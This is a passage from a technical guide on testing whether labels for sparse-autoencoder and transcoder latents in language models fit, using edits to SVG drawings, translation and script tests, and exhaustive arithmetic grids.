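Some conflict remains, because Tarng and colleagues add that the latents in Haiku 3.5 were resilient to such changes too. The colour of the head may matter more than the colour of the eyes. A yellow circle strongly suggests a smiley, so making it blue weakens the evidence that the drawing is a face. Once the face is clear, blue eyes may activate the latents as well as black ones. Or both words may describe the same result, since an activation that drops from 8 to 5 has changed a lot but may still count as firing. Testing each head colour with each eye colour, and reporting the activations, would settle both points.

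Some of these edits change the drawing more than they seem to. Deleting a character from a line of ASCII art moves the rest of the line to the left, which can push an eye out of place. If an SVG file has a `viewBox`, an attribute that fixes the coordinate system, doubling the image's width and height only enlarges the picture, and a latent for eyes should keep firing. Without a `viewBox`, the circles stay the same size while the canvas grows, so the face in the example could end up small and in a corner. Tarng and colleagues don't say which of these they tried.

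### Eyes and noses on a dog

The rearrangement experiments used Sonnet 4.5 base and an SVG dog that a language model had drawn. Four lines of code defined the eyes and pupils. When Tarng and colleagues rearranged these lines, three still activated the latent, but the circle they had moved to the top of the file, above the code for the dog's torso, no longer did.

The first shape drawn was a torso rather than a head, so the context required for this latent to fire may be "an animal drawing has begun", which is looser than the face circle suggested by the Haiku experiments. The latent also fired on the dog's ears and nose, which is unexpected for the label "eyes". Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds, and report that each latent's strongest activations were on the correct parts. So "eyes" may be a good label at a high activation threshold, and "parts of an animal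 that could be eyes" at a lower one.

Tarng and colleagues then tried a dog that a person had drawn. They again found latents for the eyes, mouth, legs and head, but no nose latent fired. In this file, the circle for the nose came before the eyes. When they moved the circle after the eyes, a nose latent fired.

When the nose first appeared, the text didn't yet contain the eyes that would have identified it, and a small circle on an animal could still have become an eye or a spot. Without the second test, a tester could have mistaken the latent's failure to activate there for evidence that the label "nose" was too broad, or that the latent worked only on drawings by language models. Before treating a missing activation as evidence against a label, a tester can cover everything after the token and check whether a person could still recognise the part.

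Noses and eyes don't normally overlap, so this edit should leave the picture unchanged. That makes it a better minimal pair than moving eyes behind a yellow head. It shows that order matters, but the latent could still be responding to whatever circle comes after the eyes. Moving a spot on the dog's back to the same place in the code would test that. A tester could also try all six orders of the two eyes and the nose, counting each eye as one block of code. The nose follows no eyes in two of these orders, one eye in two and both eyes in two, so the activations would show whether one eye is enough.

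A latent can even appear dead because the prompts lack context. *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an automated agent for testing latents, reports one that had zero activation on every word in a vocabulary scan. The latent activated when the agent repeated the scan with "Despite" added as context.

Another control repeats the whole input without changing its order. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) compared sentences that began identically and ended differently. Given once, such sentences must produce identical activity over the shared beginning. When the researchers gave the model Mistral-7B each sentence twice, its activity over the shared words in the second copy reflected how the sentence ended. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) uses the same method with four other models, including Llama 3.2.

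For the human-drawn dog, this would mean pasting the file twice, with the nose before the eyes both times, and measuring the latent on the nose in the second copy. If the latent fires there, missing context probably explains why it didn't fire the first time. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because models may need extra training to make full use of repeated text, as Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*.

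Any circle in the second copy also comes after the eyes in the first, so this method needs its own control. The tester could write two drawings that both begin with a head and a small black circle in its centre. The eyes come next, either above the circle, which makes it a nose, or below it, which makes it a mark on the forehead. The latent's activation on the circle must be identical in the two first copies. If it is higher for the nose in the second copies, only the position of the eyes can explain the difference.

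### The mouth latent and the red collar

A latent for "mouth and lips" responded most to the curve of the first dog's left jowl. It also responded briefly to the start of the code for the tail, another curve, but stopped when the coordinates began. Tarng and colleagues then moved the jowl curves away from the eyes, the left one to the top of the file and the right one to the bottom. After this change, the latent responded most to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle, and continued responding into the bell.

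This firing is unexpected because the red rounded bar is a collar, not a mouth, though a bar like it near two eyes could easily be a mouth in another drawing. Tarng and colleagues ask whether the latent fired because of the bar's shape or because the bar was close to the eyes, either in the code or in the picture, and leave the question for later work.

The collar's ranking as strongest after the edit doesn't show whether its activation rose or stayed the same while the jowl's fell. If it rose, something in the preceding code must have caused the rise, because the collar's own shape, colour and coordinates didn't change. For instance, the collar may have become the first plausible mouth after the eyes.

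The order of the code and the layout of the picture can vary independently in SVG, so edits can test the three explanations separately. Each edit below starts from the version in which the collar activated the latent. Each entry gives the predicted effect on the collar's activation if only the corresponding explanation is right.

| Edit | Red rounded shape | Soon after the eyes in the code | Close to the eyes in the picture |
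|---|---|---|---|
| Make the collar blue and angular | falls | stays | stays |
| Move its line after the legs | stays | falls | stays |
| Change its coordinates to put it by the tail | stays | stays | falls |

If two of the edits lower the activation, the latent probably uses both cues. For the second edit, the tester should render both versions to check whether the collar now covers something it didn't before.

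The third edit also puts new numbers into the code, and the latent might respond to those. Shifting the whole dog is a good control because it changes the coordinates but not the parts' relative positions. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted or rotated 1,085 SVG drawings by rewriting their coordinates, then asked language models the same questions about every version. Most models scored above 80% on a measure of how consistent their answers were. If shifting the whole dog lowers the activation as much as moving the collar does, the third edit provides little evidence about whether closeness to the eyes matters.

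### Who drew the pictures?

Claude drew the smiley faces, a language model drew the first dog, and the models under test were also versions of Claude. A model's drawings probably follow the conventions that are easiest for similar models to predict, so latents could look more reliable on these drawings than on SVG code in general.

The order of the shapes is one such convention. *Empowering LLMs to Understand and Generate Complex Vector Graphics* (2024) describes drawings that begin with a few basic shapes and gradually add detail, and compares this to how human designers work. That order suits latents that need context. The human-drawn dog had its nose before its eyes, and this small departure from the order was enough to stop the nose latent from activating. One drawing can't show how often this happens.

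The human-drawn dog also had separate circles for its parts, which many SVG files don't. Qiu and colleagues built 1,000 drawings of handwritten digits out of irregular closed outlines, with no separate components to identify. People recognise the digits easily, but GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in 2024, named only 13% of them correctly from the code, compared with 10% for guessing. If an eye latent doesn't activate on a traced outline of a face, the tester should ask the model what the drawing shows. If the model doesn't recognise a face, the latent's failure to activate is only weak evidence against the label.

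*VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one larger collection of drawings from outside the laboratory. It contains about 7,000 SVG files from GitHub, with written descriptions that would help a tester find the ones with eyes. The files are all 2,000 to 8,000 tokens long, far longer than a smiley, and the models under test may have seen some of them in training. Even so, a tester could remove the labels from a few hundred of these drawings and measure how often the latent fires on eyes and how often on other small shapes.

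## Translation tests: does the latent follow the meaning, the language or the script?

The eye latent in Claude Haiku 3.5 fired on prose about eyes in several languages as well as on drawings. Translation is supposed to preserve only a sentence's meaning. It changes the tokens and often their number, and it can change the word order and the script. If a latent still fires on the translation, it can't be responding to a single English word.

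However, a latent that fires on foreign text may be following the language or the script instead of the meaning. Serbian helps separate these because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and text can be converted from one to the other without loss. If we add Russian, which also uses Cyrillic, five sentences are enough to distinguish four labels. The last two sentences mean "The bill arrived on Tuesday".

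| Input | "dogs" | "the English word *dog*" | "Serbian text" | "Cyrillic script" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My dog sleeps by the door | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| Moj pas spava pored vrata (Serbian) | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Мој пас спава поред врата (Serbian) | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| Рачун је стигао у уторак (Serbian) | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| Счёт пришёл во вторник (Russian) | silent | silent | silent | fires |

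Published tests tend to cover some rows of this table and leave out others, most often the sentences about the bill.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires on its concept, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent, 34M/31164353, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in parentheses, where such articles often give the English name. The latent fired strongly on all six sentences and had the highest average activation of any latent in the SAE on each one.

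This rules out the English name as an explanation, and probably its sound too. The Japanese, Korean and Greek sentences begin with a rough phonetic spelling of the English "Golden Gate", but the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it. A latent for the combination of "golden" and "gate" would also activate on all of them, since every sentence includes those words in translation somewhere (the Greek one uses them for the strait). Kyiv has a medieval city gate with the same Russian name as the strait, so a Russian sentence about that gate would be a good look-alike for testing this possibility.

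The bigger problem is that the six sentences share much more than the bridge. All are encyclopedia openings about a suspension bridge in San Francisco, so a latent for "San Francisco", "suspension bridges" or "encyclopedia entries on landmarks" would give the same six results. The missing control is the same kind of sentence, in the same languages, about another bridge. The Akashi Kaikyō Bridge in Japan is also a suspension bridge over a strait, so a latent for "suspension bridges" should fire on it and one for "San Francisco" should not. The reverse is true for an article on Alcatraz, the prison island in San Francisco Bay. The Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland is the hardest to tell apart from the original bridge, because it shares the city and is partly a suspension bridge.

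Because the latent is known to respond weakly to similar bridges and nearby attractions, it is fairer to test whether it still ranks first on these controls than whether it activates at all. The same SAE has latents for other places in San Francisco, and one of those should outrank it on the Alcatraz sentence. Ranking by average activation also favours latents that stay active throughout the sentence over ones that activate strongly on the name alone, so it would be worth checking whether the response peaks at the bridge's name or at "San Francisco".

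Two other results narrow the possible explanations a little. The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, so encyclopedic wording can't be the whole explanation. When Templeton and colleagues set the latent to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That is evidence about the latent's effect on the output, but it would be strange if the latent represented suspension bridges in general.

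### "The opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The sentence stops at an opening quotation mark, where the next word should be the opposite of "small". Their latents came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict the output of part of the model instead of reconstructing its own input.

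The researchers found that the languages shared three main groups of latents: one for smallness, one for opposites and one that promotes words for "large". Other latents were specific to one language. Some responded to, say, an opening quotation mark in French or the beginning of a Chinese document, and others promoted the answer in that language, such as the Chinese word for "big".

How many latents the languages share depends on the measure. Of the 27 latents in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three of the simplified diagrams that show which latents influenced the answer. A label such as "opposites, in any language" may therefore fit a group of latents without fitting every member.

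The three prompts are all positive tests for the shared latents. To test the labels further, the researchers mostly changed the latents instead of the text. They suppressed the latents for opposites and switched on latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then answered each of the three prompts with a synonym of "small" in that prompt's language. This is good evidence that both groups of latents work across languages, although the synonym latents had to be set to about six times their normal activation.

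A larger set of prompts can provide the negative tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons instead of latents. It asks for the opposites of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages, which makes 54 prompts. A candidate for "small" should respond to 9 of them and not to the other 45, while a candidate for "Chinese" should respond to 6 and not to the other 48. The analysis found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language, but only tens that encode the word's meaning or a related attribute. Testing a label like "opposites" would also require prompts that ask for synonyms, because all 54 ask for opposites.

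The Anthropic researchers also compared whole paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations. If $A$ is the set of latents that fire on one text and $B$ the set that fire on the other, their overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. Translations overlapped most in the model's middle layers, while latents near its input and output were mostly specific to a language. A silent result in the last layers is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks a shared representation than one in the middle.

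Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between translations grew as the passages got longer. This could have been a side effect of stray activations accumulating, so they compared only the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, but less when they were unrelated. They conclude that the model has a fuller understanding later in the context. If a latent doesn't fire on a short translated sentence, it's worth trying the sentence again at the end of a translated paragraph.

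### Latents that mark a language

For a latent labelled "French text", the predictions are reversed: translating a French sentence into English should switch the latent off, while changing the topic should make no difference. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such latents in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 100 sentences that translators had rendered into ten languages, so the topics were the same in every language. If $\mu^L$ is a latent's mean activation on language $L$, its score for that language is

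$$\nu^L = \mu^L - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{K \neq L} \mu^K$$

which is the mean for $L$ minus the average of the other nine means. For most languages, one latent scored far above the rest.

A latent can score high for one language and still respond to others. Take an invented latent with a mean activation of 10 on French, 8 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages. Its French score is 10 − 8/9, or about 9.1, which is higher than the score of a latent with 9 on French and 0 everywhere else. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the latent with the second-highest score for French was also one of the top two for Spanish. "French" is probably too narrow a label for such a latent, and testing it on Portuguese or Italian sentences would help show whether "Romance languages" is better. Reporting the highest of the other nine means next to the score would reveal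 these cases.

Deng and colleagues then asked whether language latents respond only to words of their language. They had GPT-4o write five sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and made eight variants of each sentence by swapping the noun for its equivalent in another language. One English example describes a visit to a museum and ends with "gallery", which becomes "galería" in the Spanish variant. They measured the latents on the noun, with and without the words before it.

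| Noun | Latent | Result after a Spanish beginning, compared with the noun alone |
|---|---|---|
| French | Spanish | rises, but stays below its level on a Spanish noun in the same place |
| Korean | Spanish | rises, by less than for the French noun |
| French | French | falls |
| Korean | Korean | falls, by less than the French latent does on the French noun |

The noun is the same with and without the Spanish beginning, so the activation of a latent for Spanish words alone should not have changed. Deng and colleagues infer that these latents also respond to the linguistic context. That seems right, though five sentences per language is a small sample. Adding a beginning also moves the noun from the start of the text to the end of a sentence, which might itself change an activation. A Korean beginning before the French noun would control for this, since it moves the noun equally far without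 adding Spanish.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the Spanish latent means "the text so far is Spanish" or "the next word will be Spanish". Both are true in ordinary Spanish text, but in a translation request only one may be. An English request to translate an English sentence into Spanish is almost entirely English, but Spanish should come next. A Spanish request to translate a Spanish sentence into English reverses the languages. Measuring the latent on the last token of each prompt would show which label fits better.

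There is some evidence that the Chinese latent follows the language of the next word. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examines cases in which a model switches into Chinese unprompted. In all five models, the latent's average pre-activation (the weighted sum before negative values become zero) rose over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the first Chinese token. A pre-activation can rise while the latent stays at zero, so this doesn't show that the latent fired early. But subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

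### Changing the script and keeping the language

When a language has its own script, ordinary text can't distinguish a latent for the language from a latent for the script. For example, a latent that fires only on Korean sentences could be labelled "Korean" or "Korean letters". Transliterating the sentences can separate the two, because it changes the script without translating the text.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used this method on Llama and Gemma models. They converted sentences in Hindi, Russian, Chinese, Korean and other languages into Latin letters (romanization). For each version of the text, they selected the neurons and SAE latents that were active mainly in one language or a few. To qualify, a latent had to be active in at least 98% of the sentences and 10% of the tokens of some language.

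The sets for the original and romanized texts typically had an overlap below 0.3. For comparison, two sets of 100 latents with 40 in common have an overlap of 0.25. The overlap between the romanized texts and English was close to zero, so the model wasn't simply treating Latin letters as English. Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script. The overlap with the original text was then much higher, at around 0.60, and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. They conclude that these neurons and latents mainly encode surface form, especially script.

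This seriously challenges labels like "Hindi", but it doesn't refute any particular latent's label. Verma and colleagues selected the set of latents for each script separately and compared the sets, so they didn't follow single latents from one script to the other. A latent active in 99% of the ordinary Hindi sentences and 97% of the romanized ones could be in the first set and missing from the second, despite behaving almost the same on both. The direct test is to record the same latent's activation on both versions of each sentence.

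How well the models understood the romanized text is also uncertain. Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English and scored the output against reference translations. Romanization lowered Llama 3 8B's score only from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, but from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.68 to 0.14 for Korean. They argue that the larger models' scores rule out poor comprehension as the explanation for the low overlap. That is convincing for Russian but not for Korean, where a latent for the language could fail to activate because the model doesn't recognise romanized Korean.

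Serbian avoids most of this problem, since both of its scripts are in everyday use. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, ran 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts through five Gemma 3 models and compared all the latents active on the last token. The average overlap was 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts, and it rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. A follow-up with 300 sentences, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, added English and Russian and changed one attribute at a time:

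| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap in Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language, in the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

Changing the script matters less here than changing the wording, which looks like the opposite of what Verma and colleagues found. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, also reports experiments in which models encoded concepts identically in native script and in Latin letters.

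I don't think these results conflict as much as they seem to.

Verma and colleagues looked only at latents that mark a language, while Karne counted every active latent, including those that represent the sentence's content. A change of script could replace most of the language latents and leave most of the content latents active. The obvious next test is to take latents that respond to Serbian in one script and measure them on the same sentences in the other script.

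### Do content labels hold in other languages?

Many individual latents can fail even when the sets of latents overlap heavily. In the follow-up study, Karne therefore tested single latents against their labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory, which were written by language models. The test used latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. If such a label is correct, the latent should also fire on the Serbian version.

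Many latents did not reliably follow the meaning. They missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The problem was worse in later layers. Karne suggests that the labels describe how latents behave in the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data. If so, a latent labelled "violent content" might need the label "violent content, most reliably in English", which matters to anyone who uses it to monitor text in other languages.

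The factor of four is probably too high an estimate of the difference between languages. Karne chose the latents because they fired on the English sentence, which gives the English paraphrase an advantage, so Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used to select the latents. Karne also measured only the last token, so a latent that fired in the middle of a Serbian sentence and then stopped would count as a miss. Feature absorption could also explain some of the misses.

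### Results that mislead

Each result of a translation test has a natural reading and at least one other possible cause.

| Result | Natural reading | Other possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on the translation | follows the meaning | an untranslated name or a borrowed word | put the same name in an unrelated sentence |
| Silent on the translation | tied to the original words or language | a mistranslation, or a language the model barely knows | have a speaker check it, and ask the model to translate it back |
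| Fires on every topic in one language | marks the language | marks the script | use another language in the same script |
| Silent after transliteration | marks the script | the model can't read the new version | ask the model to translate it |
| Fires on a foreign word in a mixed sentence | follows the context | the word exists in both languages | measure the word by itself |

Mistranslation is a particular risk when a language model writes the translations. Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase the English sentences and translate the paraphrases, then asked speakers of each language to check them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without changes, 91% of the Russian ones and only 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections changed no more than three words, and the corrections made no clear difference to the overall results. But when testing one latent on a few sentences, a single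 wrong word can change the result. For example, if a translator renders the "bank" of a river as a financial bank, a latent for rivers may correctly stay inactive.

Names can cause the opposite error by making a latent fire for the wrong reason. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so "San Francisco" can appear in a Vietnamese sentence exactly as it does in English. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), which compares English and Finnish, notes that shared names could account for some of the similarity between translations. Its baseline pairs each sentence with the translation of a different one. This shows how similar unrelated sentences are, but it removes shared names along with shared meaning, so it can't separate their effects. A Vietnamese sentence about the weather in San Francisco can, because it contains the name without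 mentioning the bridge. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to it as strongly as to the Wikipedia sentence, the name is enough to explain the result.

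## Arithmetic latents: trying every combination instead of choosing examples

In all the cases so far, somebody had to choose the inputs, so a wrong label could survive because nobody thought of the sentence that would refute it. Sums of two small numbers avoid this problem because there are few enough to test them all. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They filled the template `calc: a+b=` with every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the activations on the equals sign for all 10,000 prompts. An operand plot shows one latent's results as a grid, with a cell for each pair of numbers (the operands). The grid is a larger version of the four-cell factorial design suggested for the latent for functions that add.

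Like the latents for "the opposite of small", the arithmetic latents come from a transcoder instead of an SAE, but testing their labels works the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues adapted the plots from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which used them for single neurons in Llama 3 8B and other models. Findings about neurons are probably informative about transcoder latents too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that about half of the active latents in late layers closely match a single neuron.

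### Reading the grid

If the first number runs up the side of the grid and the second along the bottom, the shape of the filled area shows what the latent responds to.

| Pattern | What matters to the latent | Example | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One horizontal or vertical line | the value of one number | the first number is 36 | 100 |
| Parallel stripes, ten apart | the last digit of one number | the second number ends in 9 | 1,000 |
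| One diagonal line | the sum | the sum is 95 | 96 |
| Parallel diagonals, ten apart | the last digit of the sum | the sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| Isolated points that repeat every ten cells | the pair of last digits | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | 200 |
| A wide diagonal band | the approximate sum | the sum is between 90 and 94 | 465 |

A wide horizontal or vertical band means the latent responds to the approximate size of one number, and a single blurred patch means it responds to the approximate size of both.

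Haiku uses several of these types together. For 36+59, one group of latents computes that the sum is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they lead to 95. Ameisen and colleagues put latents with no clear pattern in a "miscellaneous" group and found that they had less influence on the answer. The plots of these latents often look like mixtures of the other types.

### A latent that should fill 200 cells

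One of the latents active on 36+59 is labeled `_6 + _9`, where the underscore stands for any digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes it as responding to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order. Ten numbers on each side of the grid end in 6 and ten end in 9, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 cells with the 6 first and another 100 with the 9 first. The latent should therefore fill 200 cells, or 2% of the grid. A latent for `_9 + _9` should fill only 100, because swapping the numbers gives the same set of cells.

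Now suppose that a tester has only seen this latent fire on 36+59 and suspects that it represents "the sum is 95". Assume for the example that the latent fires on exactly its 200 cells. The tester tries eight more sums:

| Sum | Total | "the sum is 95" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6+89 | 95 | fires | fires |
| 16+79 | 95 | fires | fires |
| 26+69 | 95 | fires | fires |
| 46+49 | 95 | fires | fires |
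| 36+58 | 94 | silent | silent |
| 35+59 | 94 | silent | silent |
| 36+60 | 96 | silent | silent |
| 20+30 | 50 | silent | silent |

The label is wrong, even though it passes every test, including three close negatives. The tester made each positive test by moving a multiple of ten from one number to the other, which keeps the total at 95 but also keeps both last digits the same. On the full grid, the label predicts a diagonal of 96 cells, but the latent fires on only 18 of them and on 182 cells elsewhere. Testing either 41+54, which makes 95 but does not activate the latent, or 26+59, which makes 85 but does activate it, would have refuted the label.

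"The sum ends in 5" passes the same eight tests but is too broad. It covers all 200 cells on which the latent fires, but also 800 on which it doesn't. Three sums drawn at random from those ending in 5 would expose this error more than 99% of the time, so the tester wouldn't need the whole grid to find it. The grid is more useful for small errors. If the latent failed on just one of its 200 cells, 50 random positive tests would miss that cell more than three times in four.

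Even after running every input, researchers still have to choose the candidate labels. Nikankin and colleagues listed theirs after looking at the neurons' plots, then accepted a label if the prompts it covers overlapped by more than 0.6 with those that activate the neuron most. This gave labels to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. But that threshold allows many exceptions, and they report that some neurons fail to fire on prompts that their labels cover. They also acknowledge that their categories are ones people can recognise. A neuron with some other regular pattern would have stayed unlabelled or received the nearest label on the list.

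### Which sums are worth checking by hand?

Ameisen and colleagues point out a constraint that also helps a tester who can run only a few sums. If a latent reads the two numbers directly, each number makes its own contribution to the weighted sum that determines the activation:

$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the first and second number, and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

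$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the latent fires on 1+4 and on 2+3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The latent would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A latent that represents "the sum is 5" therefore can't get its input from the two numbers alone, and needs intermediate latents such as `_6 + _9`, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table latents.

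The negatives to try after 1+4 and 2+3 have activated a latent are therefore 1+3 and 2+4. The same reasoning applies to `_6 + _9`. If a latent took its input directly from the numbers and fired on both 36+59 and 59+36, it would also have to fire on 36+36 or 59+59. It might not if it took its input from other latents that respond when either number ends in 9, and Ameisen and colleagues did find latents that combine a condition on each number in this way. The cells where both numbers end in 6 or both end in 9 are still the ones to check before accepting the label.

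### What the template keeps constant

Ameisen and colleagues call operand plots "complete descriptions" of the latents, but only "on this restricted domain". Each of the 10,000 prompts contains `calc:`, a plus sign and two numbers below 100 written in digits, so the grid can't show whether a latent depends on any of these. Some latents were active on most of the prompts. Such a latent might represent addition, arithmetic in general, equals signs or text that begins with `calc:`, and its grid would look the same in each case. The grid for the `_6 + _9` latent also doesn't show whether that latent would fire on 36 × 59, or on "see pages 36 and 59".

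Labels based on digits can also be too narrow outside the template. One latent in Haiku, which fires on the numbers themselves, responds to many tokens that end in the digit 6, but also to "six" and to "June", the sixth month.

A tester can repeat the grid in other templates. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same kinds of calculation as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found the neurons that were important in all three formats and used Nikankin and colleagues' method to label each one separately in each format. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons got exactly the same labels in all three. For subtraction, multiplication and division, the share was between 20% and 25%.

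Naganna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that arithmetic is largely independent of format, because the labels overlapped a good deal even when they weren't identical (0.83 on average between two formats for addition, where 1 is a perfect match). Both readings seem fair. Some of the differences may be small, since a neuron can lose a label when its match slips from 0.61 in one format to 0.59 in another. But the comparison leaves out neurons that were important in only one format, which are the most likely to behave differently elsewhere. A label read from one template for a single neuron or latent therefore needs checking in the next.

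### Sums that nobody wrote down

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at ordinary texts on which the `_6 + _9` latent fired. Many had nothing to do with arithmetic exercises, but there was often a reason to expect a number ending in 5 that came from adding 6 and 9. They give three examples:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The latent fires where a period that began at minute 6 is about to end, at minute 45.
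- In a table of business costs, the latent fires just before $35,820, which follows $26,880 in its column.
- In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the latent fires just before the rest of the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication.

These examples suggest that the latent takes part in addition well beyond the template. But Lindsey and colleagues found the explanations after seeing where the latent fired, and a page full of numbers offers many chances to find a 6 and a 9. The business table fits less well than the other two. Lindsey and colleagues describe the cost as rising by $8,970, but the difference is $8,940. With either difference, the thousands digits are 6 and 8, so the 9 has to come from rounding.

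They tested the *Polymer* example further. First they traced which latents had influenced the model's answer, and found five that they recognised from plain sums, including `_6 + _9` and one for sums ending in 95. These worked together with latents for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. Because this tracing relies on the transcoder's approximation of the model, they then changed the latents in the model itself:

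| Change | Most likely year | Probability | Probability of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1995 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Suppress `_6 + _9` | 1997 | 54.8% | not among the top answers |
| Replace `_6 + _9` with `_9 + _9` | 1998 | 66.6% | 18.2% |

The replacement is more convincing than the suppression, because suppressing almost any latent that matters could spoil the answer. Only addition explains why the new year should end in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

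The one matching digit in the *Polymer* result could still be luck, and the result would be stronger if the replacement worked on twenty citations. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36+59, the model answered 98, ending in 8 as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the latents for the 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given a number ending in 2. They warn against reading too much into such patterns.

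These changes also test what the latent does to the output, but they don't measure how often it fires in text where nothing needs adding. To estimate that, a tester could randomly sample passages of ordinary text where the latent fires, mix them with number-filled passages where it doesn't fire, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to look for a 6 and a 9 that need adding. If that person finds them equally often in both groups, finding them where the latent fires doesn't support the claim that it represents this addition.

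Citations would also make good minimal pairs, though Lindsey and colleagues do not report any such pairs. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and so would volume 35 of a journal founded in 1961. The first year comes from adding 36 to 1959, and the second from adding 35 to 1960. A latent for `_6 + _9` should therefore fire only on the first citation, while a latent for "a year ending in 5 comes next" should fire on both. The tester would need to confirm that the model completes both years correctly, because it can't do the addition if it hasn't learned when the journal was founded.

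### When can a tester try everything?

Trying every combination requires a template whose gaps each have a short, complete list of possible entries, such as numbers below 100, days of the week, dates in a year or chemical elements. The number of prompts is the product of the list lengths, so it grows quickly. Two numbers below 100 make 10,000 prompts, while three numbers below 100, or two below 1,000, make a million.

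For larger numbers, a tester can test a sample of the sums or combine cells. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses a 10 × 10 grid for each digit position, such as the tens, and plots a neuron's average activation for each pair of digits in that position. But averaging hides exceptions, so a latent that fires strongly on a tenth of the sums in a cell looks the same as one that fires a tenth as strongly on all of them.

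Llama 3's tokenizer represents every number below 1,000 as a single token, so the prompts in a grid all have the same number of tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that split numbers into digits might give different results.

The entries don't have to be numbers; they can also be months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, and it uses the same 28 neurons for this as for other kinds of addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which presents the same work, shows grids for individual neurons in four tasks, and the patterns look much alike in all four.

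Twelve starting months and delays of one to twelve months give only 144 questions. Testing them all can separate a latent for the answer from one for the intermediate sum. The answer is July for 12 of the questions, but the starting month's number and the delay add up to 7 in six of them and to 19 in the other six. A latent for "July" should therefore fire on all 12, and a latent for "the sum is 19" only on the six that start in July or later.

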